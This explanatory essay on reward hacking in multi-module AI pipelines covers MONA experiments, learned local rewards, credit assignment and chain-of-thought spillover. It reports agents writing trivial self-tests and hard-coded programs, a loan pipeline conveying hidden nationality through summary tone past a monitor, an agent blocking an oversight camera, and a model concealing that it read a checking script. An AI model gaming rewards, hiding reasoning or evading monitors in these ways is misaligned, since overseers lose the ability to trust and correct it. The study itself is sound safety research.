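In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then a program. A frozen copy of the same model scored each test 1 if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The frozen copy was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the problem. The experiment represents work in which people rely on an AI for some of the evidence about its own performance. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was told to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

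Invented scores show why the two methods diverge. In the experiment, the test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose that thorough tests earn 0.9 and the model's program then passes 60% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and the program passes them all. Without the length penalty, the totals are

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.08.$$

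Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08 when it trains the first step, and favours the thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and checked the programs on hidden, high-quality tests. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did badly on the hidden tests, where the MONA agent did much better. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned the input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

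The tests had begun to narrow before the reward curves clearly showed hacking. One task was to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a string. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent's tests used only single words or empty strings, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. Both agents' tests contained mistakes. Someone reading the tests at that point might have noticed the problem earlier than someone watching the scores.

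In an interview, Filan (2025) asked MONA co-author David Lindner why the method avoided trivial tests. A trivial test is valid and correct, so it gets full marks under the scoring instructions. If trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9, MONA favours neither, while ordinary training still favours the trivial ones by 0.4. Lindner replied that the model did not start out writing trivial tests and nothing in MONA pushed it towards them. He thought the more important reason was that the grader probably also favoured thorough tests, although its instructions did not ask for this. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

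Lindner argued that a human overseer would have the same vague preference and would find ten identical tests odd without knowing what they were for. That is plausible, and both methods used the same grader, so its preference cannot explain the difference between them. But the result still depends on that preference. Removing credit for later results removes the incentive for a bad message, but the local score or the model's existing habits must still favour a good one. A builder could add coverage to the test writer's specification instead of relying on the grader to reward it.

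### Loan decisions made from a rewritten application

The second experiment used a pipeline with two modules. The first read a loan application and summarized the facts that mattered, and the second read only the summary and accepted or rejected the application. Under the local specification, the summary must not reveal the applicant's nationality. A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash checked each summary for direct or indirect mentions of nationality and imposed a penalty of up to 1. Gemini 1.5 Flash also served as both modules, which shared the same weights.

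Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that nationality would be very useful for predicting the correct decision. They first marked each application for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, then reversed a random 30% of these labels. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow agreed with the label 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

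The information measure from the previous section shows how strong the incentive to break the specification was. The two labels are equally common, so knowing the label takes one bit. Cash flow supplies about 0.12 of that bit, and nationality supplies all of it. A summary that covertly revealed which of two nationalities an applicant had would give the second module about eight times as much information about the label as one that followed its specification.

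Over five random seeds, the MONA pipeline reached roughly the best score possible without nationality. The ordinary pipeline scored well above that, nearly perfectly. The monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of 1 for both, so they did not reveal the difference.

The high score already suggested that the ordinary pipeline was using nationality. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct label the same. The ordinary pipeline's reward fell sharply, while the MONA pipeline's stayed about the same. The second module never saw the application, so nationality could have reached it only through the summary, which was supposed to leave nationality out. Ordinary training had led the pipeline to pass nationality through the summary, and MONA had not.

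In another test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the second module with a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash that had not trained on these summaries, and measured the share of the pipeline's reward that was lost. MONA lost about 50%, because its first module wrote neutral summaries and its second module had learned to make good decisions from them. The ordinary pipeline lost little early in training, but its loss later rose to about the same level. They infer that its first module initially learned to sway any reader, and that the two modules then developed a convention that an outside reader could not follow as well. Late in training, only the change of nationality still distinguished the two methods.

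MONA's second module still trained on the final result, as in the sequential training of concept models, where the second module could exploit by-products of honest scores. The loan decision module had the same opportunity, but changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions, so the summaries apparently contained few usable by-products. The starting model may partly explain this. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary pipeline still passed nationality on without mentioning it openly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the experiment, which limited the behaviours that could emerge in training. Concealment can therefore arise without a monitor, and removing the one in this pipeline would not have made the summaries more open.

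### A camera that can be blocked

The third experiment used a less realistic setting with longer episodes. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants the agent to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

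Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer's approval by computing how much future reward a well-behaved agent could expect from each situation, and added random noise to represent a worse overseer. They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count, from a single step (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary training). With exact approval and a one-step horizon, the agent behaved as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large noise, it performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera.

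Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon before it could do the task, but it blocked the camera less than it did with very noisy approval. So the short horizon protects against the hack, while approval helps the agent do the task. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe because the hack took more steps. Builders usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to make a cautious guess at the horizon.

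Looking further ahead does not always earn an agent more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent looking one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while one looking two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon could happen to carry out the first part of a long hack because it looked good at the time. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack.

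Another experiment trained a neural network on the same task, with one set of runs starting from an agent that already always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This is evidence that MONA does more than steer the agent away from ever trying the hack.

### Approval that has to be learned

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a solution to the task the designer wanted done, which no overseer of a realistic task has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when a model has to learn the approval from examples. Heath, an independent researcher, first confirmed the original contrast using the data DeepMind had released for its neural-network runs, without repeating those runs at full length. Heath then trained two simple classifiers on sampled steps, one to predict whether a step belonged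 to intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it belonged to hacking. The approval was the difference between their predictions.

| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

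The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera in that run, but it also failed at the task in nearly nine episodes out of ten. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the training was far too short to tell whether longer runs would bring competence or hacking. Most settings were run only once. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, so someone had to be able to recognise the hack, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. The experiment provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, and mainly shows that poor approval can leave an agent nearly useless.

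Other tests are hard to find, especially on larger language models, and there may be none. Farquhar and colleagues report one of their own in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to share out the wins at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so the test could not show whether MONA prevents such collusion. The researchers suspect faults in the training setup. The test is relevant to pipelines because its agents were separate, like modules with separate weights. The evidence that MONA blocks a private convention between two modules comes from one model playing both parts.

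### Myopic training and far-sighted models

A model trained without credit for later results may still take them into account. A language model that learned only to predict the next word can still write a coherent paragraph, because the text it imitates came from people who planned. Farquhar and colleagues credit a version of this objection to Richard Ngo's 2020 post *Arguments Against Myopic Training*.

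Part of the objection is that the overseer can misjudge where a plan is heading. Filan put to Lindner Ngo's example of an AI writing a book and receiving approval for each paragraph. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because the book seems likely to sell. If the book is turning into propaganda and the overseer does not realise it, the approval rewards the start of a plan the overseer would reject. The agent can hack the reward by making the future the overseer imagines more attractive, which gives it a reason to plan many steps ahead.

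This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, under which the agent still has an incentive to control the approval. It also gives less reason to expect hacks to stay small, because a rating of one step can depend on a forecast of many. A narrow local specification reduces the problem. Under the query writer's rubric, a grader checks whether the query names both mountains and adds no facts, which doesn't require imagining the rest of the run. However, such a rating contains little foresight.

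The other part concerns the model's own goals. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe an agent that reasons about its goals while it works and picks an action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA does not reward this, but a model might acquire the tendency from earlier training, and its goals need not match its reward. The researchers do not think this will necessarily happen, but accept it as a reasonable concern. MONA removes one cause of far-sighted hacking, so it supports stronger conclusions about what tuning will produce than about what may already be in the pretrained models that most pipeline modules start from.

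### The costs that the authors accept

MONA is not designed to prevent single-step hacking. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input and returned the expected output, which passed the tests without solving the problem. A penalty for long programs limited this. Lindner told Filan that this hard-coding was more common under ordinary training than with MONA. He expects multi-step hacking to be the more severe problem in future systems and much harder to fix.

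Current language models already hack rewards within a single step. The reward hacking in Mahmoud and colleagues' work was of this kind, since each answer earned its own rubric score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes another case, in which a model wrote one reply at a time and a reward model scored each one. The scores kept rising while results on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then declined. In multi-turn conversations, the model exploited some of the same patterns, such as asking several questions at once. Withholding credit for later turns would not have removed the reward that each reply earned by itself.

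To keep single-step hacks manageable, Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that one step cannot do unacceptable harm. The module is the natural step in a pipeline, but some modules are too large. A research module that runs fifty searches before it reports could carry out a multi-step hack within what the builder treats as one step.

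With MONA, a model also misses out on strategies that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues, like Byrnes, think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it does not maximize the total. It is worth using only when the measured reward is untrustworthy, as in the coding task, where MONA scored lower on the training measure and higher on the hidden tests.

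For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They judged that people could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria that resist it.

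They were firmer about the existing practice of training a system on a monitor's score while also giving its early steps credit for the final result. They wrote that developers should not do this unless they can accept concealed reasoning. A pipeline builder follows this practice by combining a reward for correct answers with a check on the wording of a query.

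## How can outcome information return through a local score?

Myopic training gives a module no credit for later results, but this does not help if the module's own score already reflects them. A score can depend only on the module's input and output and still predict the final answer. Tuning on such a score works much like tuning on the outcome metric.

### Local rewards that predict the result

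OPTIMAS, the method of Wu and colleagues, is the clearest case, because prediction is its purpose. Each module $k$ has a reward function $r_k(x_k, y_k)$, which takes the module's input and output and returns a number. All the functions run on one eight-billion-parameter language model, with a small separate output layer for each module. In form, $r_k$ is a local score. Its content comes from a requirement that Wu and colleagues call local–global alignment. For any two outputs $y_k^+$ and $y_k^-$ that the module might produce,

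$$r_k(x_k, y_k^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid y_k^+\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid y_k^-\big],$$

where the averages cover everything the downstream modules might do with each output. An output may earn a higher local reward only if it leads to a final result that is at least as good on average.

The training data for $r_k$ come from running the rest of the pipeline:

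1. Run the pipeline up to module $k$ and keep a record of everything before it.
2. Sample two outputs from the module, for instance at a higher temperature.
3. Run the downstream modules several times from each output and average the outcome metric.
4. Label the output with the higher average as the preferred one, $y_k^+$.

The reward function then learns from these pairs by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k, y_k^+) - r_k(x_k, y_k^-)\big)\big],$$

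where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred output gets a clearly higher reward.

Suppose that the query "state of Mount Tamalpais, state of Mount Diablo" leads to a correct answer in seven runs out of ten, and "Tamalpais Diablo California California" in nine. The procedure labels the second query as preferred. The reward function takes only the question and the query as input, but it learns to give high scores to queries that contain a likely answer. Wu and colleagues prove that with enough data and a particular model of noise in the labels, the best local reward $r_k$ is $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k]$, the expected final result multiplied by a positive constant $\alpha$.

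In each round of tuning, OPTIMAS picks a module at random and tunes it on $r_k$, using whichever technique suits that module's settings. It then runs the whole pipeline on a small validation set, 20 examples in the experiments, and keeps the change only if the outcome metric rises. After a successful change, it collects new pairs and updates the reward functions, because a change in one module can alter which outputs of the others lead to good results.

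That last step could let two modules develop a private convention even though they never train together. In the animal classifier, the first module might happen to score crows slightly higher than robins, and the second module could learn to use the difference. The updated reward for the first module would then favour a wider gap, because that would improve the final result. Wu and colleagues did not test for this. They suggest that aligning local rewards with global performance makes harmful emergent behaviour less likely. This is reasonable for behaviour that lowers the outcome metric, but interface repurposing raises it.

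Given two outputs with different expected results, the learned rewards gave the better one the higher score 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, which scored the outputs after seeing 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The learned rewards also reflected features of the metric. On questions that need several documents, the metric compared the words of the answer with those of a reference, so extra words lowered the score. The reward for the answer writer favoured short outputs, and the tuned prompt limited their length. Brevity does no harm here, but it wasn't part of the module's specified job.

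Wu and colleagues tested OPTIMAS on five pipelines.

| Task | Untuned pipeline | Best other tuning method | OPTIMAS | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a shopper's next product | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 14.3% |
| Answering medical research questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 1.8% |
| Searching a biomedical database | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 22.1% |
| Answering questions from several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 12.4% |
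| Writing and checking code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 9.0% |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but two rows use a weaker baseline. The 14.3% is the gain over the untuned recommender, although another tuning method had done better. The 9.0% leaves out the untuned code pipeline, which had beaten every other method. Against the best alternative in each row, the average gain is about 10.6%. That is still substantial, and OPTIMAS used about as many runs of the whole pipeline as the prompt optimizers it was compared with.

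### Credit from running the alternatives

Credit assignment methods use a team's shared result to compute a separate score for each member. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, defines the core methods as those that change how an "outcome-derived learning signal" is assigned across actions. The score a module receives this way is a share of the outcome, even though it can look like a local score.

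The most direct method reruns the pipeline with a different message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, call theirs C3. It keeps everything before the module fixed, samples $n$ alternative messages $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from the module, and runs the rest of the pipeline to the end $c$ times from each. With $R_{j,m}$ as the final result of run $m$ from message $a_j$, the value of the message and its credit are

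$$\hat Q_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} R_{j,m}, \qquad \hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \ne j} \hat Q_i.$$

A message gets positive credit if it leads to better results than the alternatives do on average. The table applies this to three possible queries about the two mountains. Each query has four invented runs, and a run's result is 1 if the final answer is correct.

| Query | Correct runs | $\hat Q_j$ | Average of the other two | Credit $\hat A_j$ |
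|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of Mount Tamalpais, state of Mount Diablo | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Tamalpais Diablo California California | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.375 | +0.625 |
| Height of Mount Diablo | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

Training on these credits makes the first query less likely, even though it fully meets its specification, and makes the second more likely. The credits correctly measure how much each query contributed to the final answer, but not whether it does what a query is supposed to do.

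Chen and colleagues also derive how noisy the credits are. If the results from one message have variance $\sigma^2$, a credit has variance $\sigma^2 n / (c(n-1))$. For right-or-wrong results $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so a credit in the example can have a standard deviation of about 0.31. On a single question, the wrong query can easily get rewarded, but these errors average out over many questions. The formula doesn't include the number of modules, so a longer pipeline adds noise only if the builder has to spread the same number of runs over more messages.

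C3 measured credit well in a pipeline where one model plans the solution to a math problem and another carries it out. Chen and colleagues compared its ranking of messages with a reference ranking based on 16 runs per message. With four runs per message, C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic, a network that predicts a message's value without running it, reached 0.29. Training with C3 raised accuracy by 8.28 percentage points compared with training that gives both models the same reward.

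These results depend on a complete record of everything the downstream modules read, including tool outputs and memory. If something relevant is missing, rerunning from the record no longer recreates the original situation. Zhang shows that a log of messages and results may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. In his example, a hidden condition determines the action, and every logged run succeeds. The same log could arise if the action caused some of the successes or if the other action would have done better.

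Other methods reduce the number of extra runs. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) credit each member with the team's result minus its result without that member. They trained a "thinker" that writes out reasoning and a "solver" that gives the answer. The thinker earned credit only if the solver did better with the reasoning than without it. On one set of mathematics problems, this beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four base models. Results elsewhere were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on a different test.

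For a query writer, removal credit would be zero on questions that the answer writer can already answer from memory. Credit would come from the other questions, where putting the answer into the query is most useful. Li and colleagues also tried having the two models rate themselves and each other. The ratings changed the reward by at most 0.2 from a base of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the reward depended mainly on the final answer rather than on a review of each model's work.

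Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, make the effect on later modules explicit. They approximate the team's expected reward as a sum of contributions, $\sum_j \varphi_j(a_j)$, one for each member's action, and fit the terms to a batch of ordinary runs. Member $k$'s credit then has two parts:

$$\hat A_k = \underbrace{\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_k]}_{\text{direct effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi_j \mid a_k] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_j]\big)}_{\text{indirect effect}},$$

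where all the averages take the messages before $k$ as given. The indirect effect pays a member for changing what later members do. Deshmukh and colleagues include it for a good reason, since later members respond to what earlier ones write, and credit that ignored this would be wrong. Under that term, though, a summary that tips a loan decision by its tone earns the same credit as one that tips it by its facts, if the effects are equal. Dropping the indirect term would not make the credit local either, because the fit to the team's reward also determines $\varphi_k$.

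So far, few methods train on credit assigned to single messages. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed 84 works collected up to May 2026 and found only one, C3, that estimates counterfactual credit for a message. Most methods assign credit to whole agents or roles.

### Approval from a simulated future

An overseer who cannot easily predict how useful a step will be might simulate the rest of the task to find out. In the previous section, myopic training kept nationality out of the summaries in the loan pipeline. Farquhar and colleagues repeated that experiment with a different source of approval. They had a frozen copy of the model accept or reject the application based on each summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary. Training was still myopic in form, because the summary's reward did not depend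 on the decision that the pipeline being trained went on to make.

The hack recurred even though the decision module was frozen and could not learn a private code. The first module learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the decision module responded to the tone. Changing only the nationality in an application changed the decisions. Freezing the decision module had removed the incentive for the two modules to agree on a private code, but the first module still had an incentive to write summaries that would sway an ordinary reader.

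Two summaries from a pipeline with ordinary training show how small the changes in wording can be. The applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned \$61,468 a year, spent \$61,113 and wanted to borrow \$5,000. When the application described a Welsh woman, the summary reported a very low debt-to-income ratio and a small loan, while the summary for an English woman pointed to very little disposable income and a margin that needed careful consideration. The figures were identical and neither summary mentioned nationality. A grader would have had little reason to object to either summary without comparing the two.

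Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for an overseer to predict whether a step will help, as in their main experiments. Next is a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market, in which traders bet on how the task will turn out. Outcome information can enter through the market even though nobody runs the pipeline. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary, expect a high reward and bet on one, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it looked promising. The reward functions in OPTIMAS are predictors of this kind, and training makes them better at predicting outcomes. Part of the protection in foresight approval therefore comes from the overseer's limited ability to predict outcomes.

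The remaining options involve running the task to its end, either in a simulator or for real. If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, training favours steps that nudge the overseer towards a hack without their noticing. If an AI finishes it there instead, the incentives resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent cannot learn to exploit anything missing from the simulator. Basing approval on the reward from the real episode recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

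### Step labels from roll-outs

The same problem affects a popular way to get scores for steps of reasoning without paying people to judge them. A program takes a partial solution, has a model complete it $N$ times, and labels the latest step with the share of completions that reach the correct answer:

$$\text{label} = \frac{\text{number of correct completions}}{N}.$$

Such a completion is called a roll-out. Each label records how often the roll-outs from a step turned out well, so it contains outcome information even though every step gets its own score, as in process supervision. A wrong step that the model usually corrects may get eight correct roll-outs out of eight, while a sound step on a harder route to the answer may get three. A person who judged each step on its merits would rank the sound step higher. A model trained on these labels can later score steps without any roll-outs.

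Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out, as sources of approval, several existing methods that label steps automatically. Such labels can still help train a model to get right answers, but they do not give the assurance a builder would want from judging the steps.

### Rewriting the specification after seeing the results

Outcome information can also return through people. Suppose a builder writes ten versions of the query writer's specification, tunes a query writer on each, measures the final accuracy of the ten pipelines and keeps the version with the highest accuracy. The builder has used final answers to choose among the local scores, even though none of those scores was computed from a final answer.

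A simple calculation shows roughly how strong this selection is. If the final accuracies of the versions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the expected accuracy of the best of $n$ versions is $m_n s$ above the average, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. In the table, $s$ is two percentage points. The last column shows the chance that at least one of the $n$ versions contains a loophole, such as failing to forbid added facts, if 5% of possible versions have one.

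| Versions tried | $m_n$ | Expected gain from keeping the best | Chance that some version has the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points | 99% |

As the builder tries more versions, the gain grows slowly, but the chance of a loophole rises quickly. If a loophole raises accuracy enough to beat every other version, the builder will choose the version that contains it. If each careful attempt has a 5% chance of containing such a loophole, the chosen specification will have one about 40% of the time after ten attempts.

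These gains assume that the builder measures accuracy exactly. If the measurement has a standard error $e$, the expected true gain falls to

$$m_n\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

The measured accuracy of a pipeline that is right about half the time has a standard error of about 11 points on 20 questions and 1.1 points on 2,000. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions then gives a true gain of about 0.5 points with 20 questions and 2.7 points with 2,000. A small test set selects poorly, which limits both the improvement and the chance of choosing a version that exploits a loophole. The validation check in OPTIMAS, which uses 20 examples, is a similarly weak filter, and the learned rewards probably carry much more outcome information.

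Choosing one of $n$ versions of a specification passes on at most $\log_2 n$ bits about the results, or 3.3 bits for ten versions. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 right-or-wrong answers could in principle pass on 10,000 bits. Farquhar and colleagues also note that gradient descent generally uses data more efficiently than evolutionary selection does. Revision by people therefore optimizes for outcomes much more weakly than end-to-end tuning does. But a few bits can matter if they decide whether to include a clause such as "the query may include a likely answer", because the local tuning that follows will exploit the clause as far as it can.

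A builder can use final outcomes to choose which messages to read, or to keep whichever wording scores best. In the first use, a wrong answer prompts the builder to read the messages behind it, and if a query is missing a mountain, the builder can fix the specification because of that error. This approach is still biased, since a builder who investigates only failures will find the messages that lower accuracy and overlook those that raise it improperly. Reading a sample of messages behind correct answers would reduce this bias.

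### When modules share weights

In all these routes, outcome information reaches a module through its score or the choice of that score. But if modules share weights, training one can change another that nobody scored, an effect called spillover. Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues studied this in reasoning models in 2025. A reasoning model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its output resemble two modules in a pipeline, with the chain of thought as the message. The researchers rewarded correct answers, penalized some property of the output, and left the chain of thought unscored.

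In one test, a model with eight billion parameters solved puzzles and submitted its answers to a checking script. The answers were random, so the only reliable way to pass was to open the script and copy them. The penalty applied when the model's output mentioned reading the script. After training, the model still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, but it mentioned reading the script less often in both its output and its chain of thought, which made the chain of thought less useful for finding out how it had solved the puzzles.

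In an earlier version of the test, with a smaller model, the penalty at first appeared to make the task harder. Models with the penalty passed 82.6% of the time on average after 10,000 episodes, 11 percentage points below those without it. But in one run that continued to 40,000 episodes, the pass rate reached 87% while a judge's score for open discussion of the script in the chain of thought fell to 0.05. Hiding the behaviour may lower the pass rate less as training continues, though one run is weak evidence.

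The researchers identified two mechanisms, which the training update makes clear. Let $z$ be the chain of thought, $y$ the output, $T$ the reward for the task and $P$ the penalty on the output. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T - P)\,\nabla \log \pi(z) + (T - P)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid z)\big],$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability that the model writes a text. The first term gives the chain of thought credit for the penalty that the output avoided. Because later text depends on earlier text, innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, so training reinforces it. This is conditional spillover, and it works just like credit for later results in a pipeline. The second term trains only the output, but it changes weights that also produce the chain of thought. A habit learned in one place can then appear in the other,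 which is parametric spillover.

Each mechanism has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes $P$ from the first term, so the chain of thought gets credit for solving the task but not for avoiding the penalty. The other remedy, called mind and face, uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so the second term no longer touches the weights that produce the reasoning. Drori and his colleagues tested these remedies in three settings, with ten runs for each arrangement:

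- On the puzzles with the checking script, the two remedies together removed the spillover completely and kept the task reward high.
- On a task of factoring the derivatives of polynomials, the penalty applied when the output contained the fully expanded derivative. The expansion disappeared from the chain of thought too. The two remedies together restored most of it with no loss of reward.
- On questions that came with a hint containing the answer, the penalty applied to mentioning the hint. Both remedies together kept the reasoning about as open as in training without a penalty, but the training reward fell close to zero. Each remedy alone also preserved the openness, at a smaller cost in reward.

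In the polynomial setting, the penalty discouraged the expansion itself, so when the expansion disappeared, the model had changed its method rather than hidden it, as the researchers acknowledged. The evidence of concealment comes from the other two settings.

Developers of large models also face this problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To preserve it, OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. This is hard in practice. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, automated graders had access to the chains of thought in some training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.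 The spillover experiments suggest that hiding the reasoning from graders is necessary but may not be sufficient, since no grader scored the reasoning in those experiments.

Many pipelines use one language model with a different prompt for each module, so the lesson applies to them directly. Prompt search can't cause parametric spillover because it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning can, unless each module has its own copy of the weights. Sharing weights doesn't always lead to spillover, though. The modules of the loan pipeline shared weights, and myopic training still produced neutral summaries.

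### Which routes reward a message for steering later modules

The routes differ in whether a module's score, or its chance of being kept, rises when its message changes what later modules do.

| Route | How outcome information enters | Does a message gain from steering later modules? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned local reward, as in OPTIMAS | Downstream runs produce the labels that train the reward, and a check on the whole pipeline accepts or rejects each change | Yes, as far as the reward predicts the effect |
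| Counterfactual credit, as in C3 | The pipeline runs to its final result from each alternative message | Yes, and more accurate credit makes the incentive stronger |
| Direct and indirect credit, as in COSAC | A model of each member's contribution fits the team's reward | Yes, and the indirect term pays for it explicitly |
| Approval from a frozen downstream module | The frozen module's result becomes the approval | Yes, if the message can sway the frozen module; a private code earns nothing |
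| Approval from a capable predictor | The predictor foresees the final result | Yes, if the predictor foresees the effect and the overseer does not see through it |
| Step labels from roll-outs | Completions show how often a step leads to a correct answer | Yes, through the steps that follow |
| Revising the specification | The builder keeps the version with the best final results | Not while a module is being tuned; across versions, yes, but weakly |
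| Shared weights, parametric spillover | Training another module changes this one | No, but its messages can change anyway |
| Shared weights, conditional spillover | An earlier message gets credit for a later module's score | Yes, and separating the weights does not remove it |

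## How much performance does local tuning give up?

A builder who keeps outcome information away from a module should expect a lower score on the outcome metric, but the loss varies widely between pipelines. It can come from three faults:

- The interface is too narrow. A later module needs something that the message has no room for. The worked specification limits a query to 100 characters, which is enough for two mountains but perhaps not for a question that compares six.
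- The specification rewards the wrong thing. If the retriever's score is the share of its passages that are relevant, five passages about Mount Tamalpais earn full marks, although the answer writer also needs one about Mount Diablo.
- The modules do not fit each other's errors. A retriever may often return a passage about a different place with the same name, and an answer writer tuned on hand-picked passages has never had to ignore one.

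A builder can widen an interface or rewrite a score without tuning on the final result. Fitting modules to each other's errors is harder, because the later module has to learn from the messages the earlier one produces, including its mistakes.

### Errors that a later module can correct

Suppose a pipeline copies answers from paper forms into a database. A reader module reports whether the applicant ticked "yes" or "no", and an entry module records the answer. One form in five has an older layout with the two boxes in the opposite order, and the reader gets every one of those forms backwards. The entry module also receives the form's layout number. When the builder tunes the entry module on the final result, it learns to reverse the reader's answer on old forms, so the database is always right.

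Someone then replaces the reader with one that handles both layouts but misreads 10% of forms at random, with errors unrelated to anything the entry module receives. The reader's local score rises from 80% to 90%. Even after retuning, the entry module cannot detect which readings are wrong, so its best option is to copy them all. The database's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

| Readings used to tune the entry module | Database correct with the old reader | Database correct with the new reader |
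|---|---|---|
| Correct readings only | 80% | 90% |
| The old reader's readings | 100% | 74% |
| The readings of whichever reader is in use | 100% | 90% |

The 74% comes from changing the reader without changing the entry module. The entry module still reverses every old form, so it gets 90% of the newer forms right but only 10% of the old ones, and $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. An entry module tuned only on correct readings never corrects anything. Its results improve whenever the reader does, but with the old reader it scores 20 points lower than a fitted module would.

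The old reader's message and the layout number together determine the true answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the new reader's message leaves about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. An accuracy score counts the wrong readings but doesn't measure whether a later module could recognise them. The specification could also require the reader to report its confidence in each reading. If its confidence were low mostly on the forms it misreads, a person could check those.

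### A better depth estimate and worse car detection

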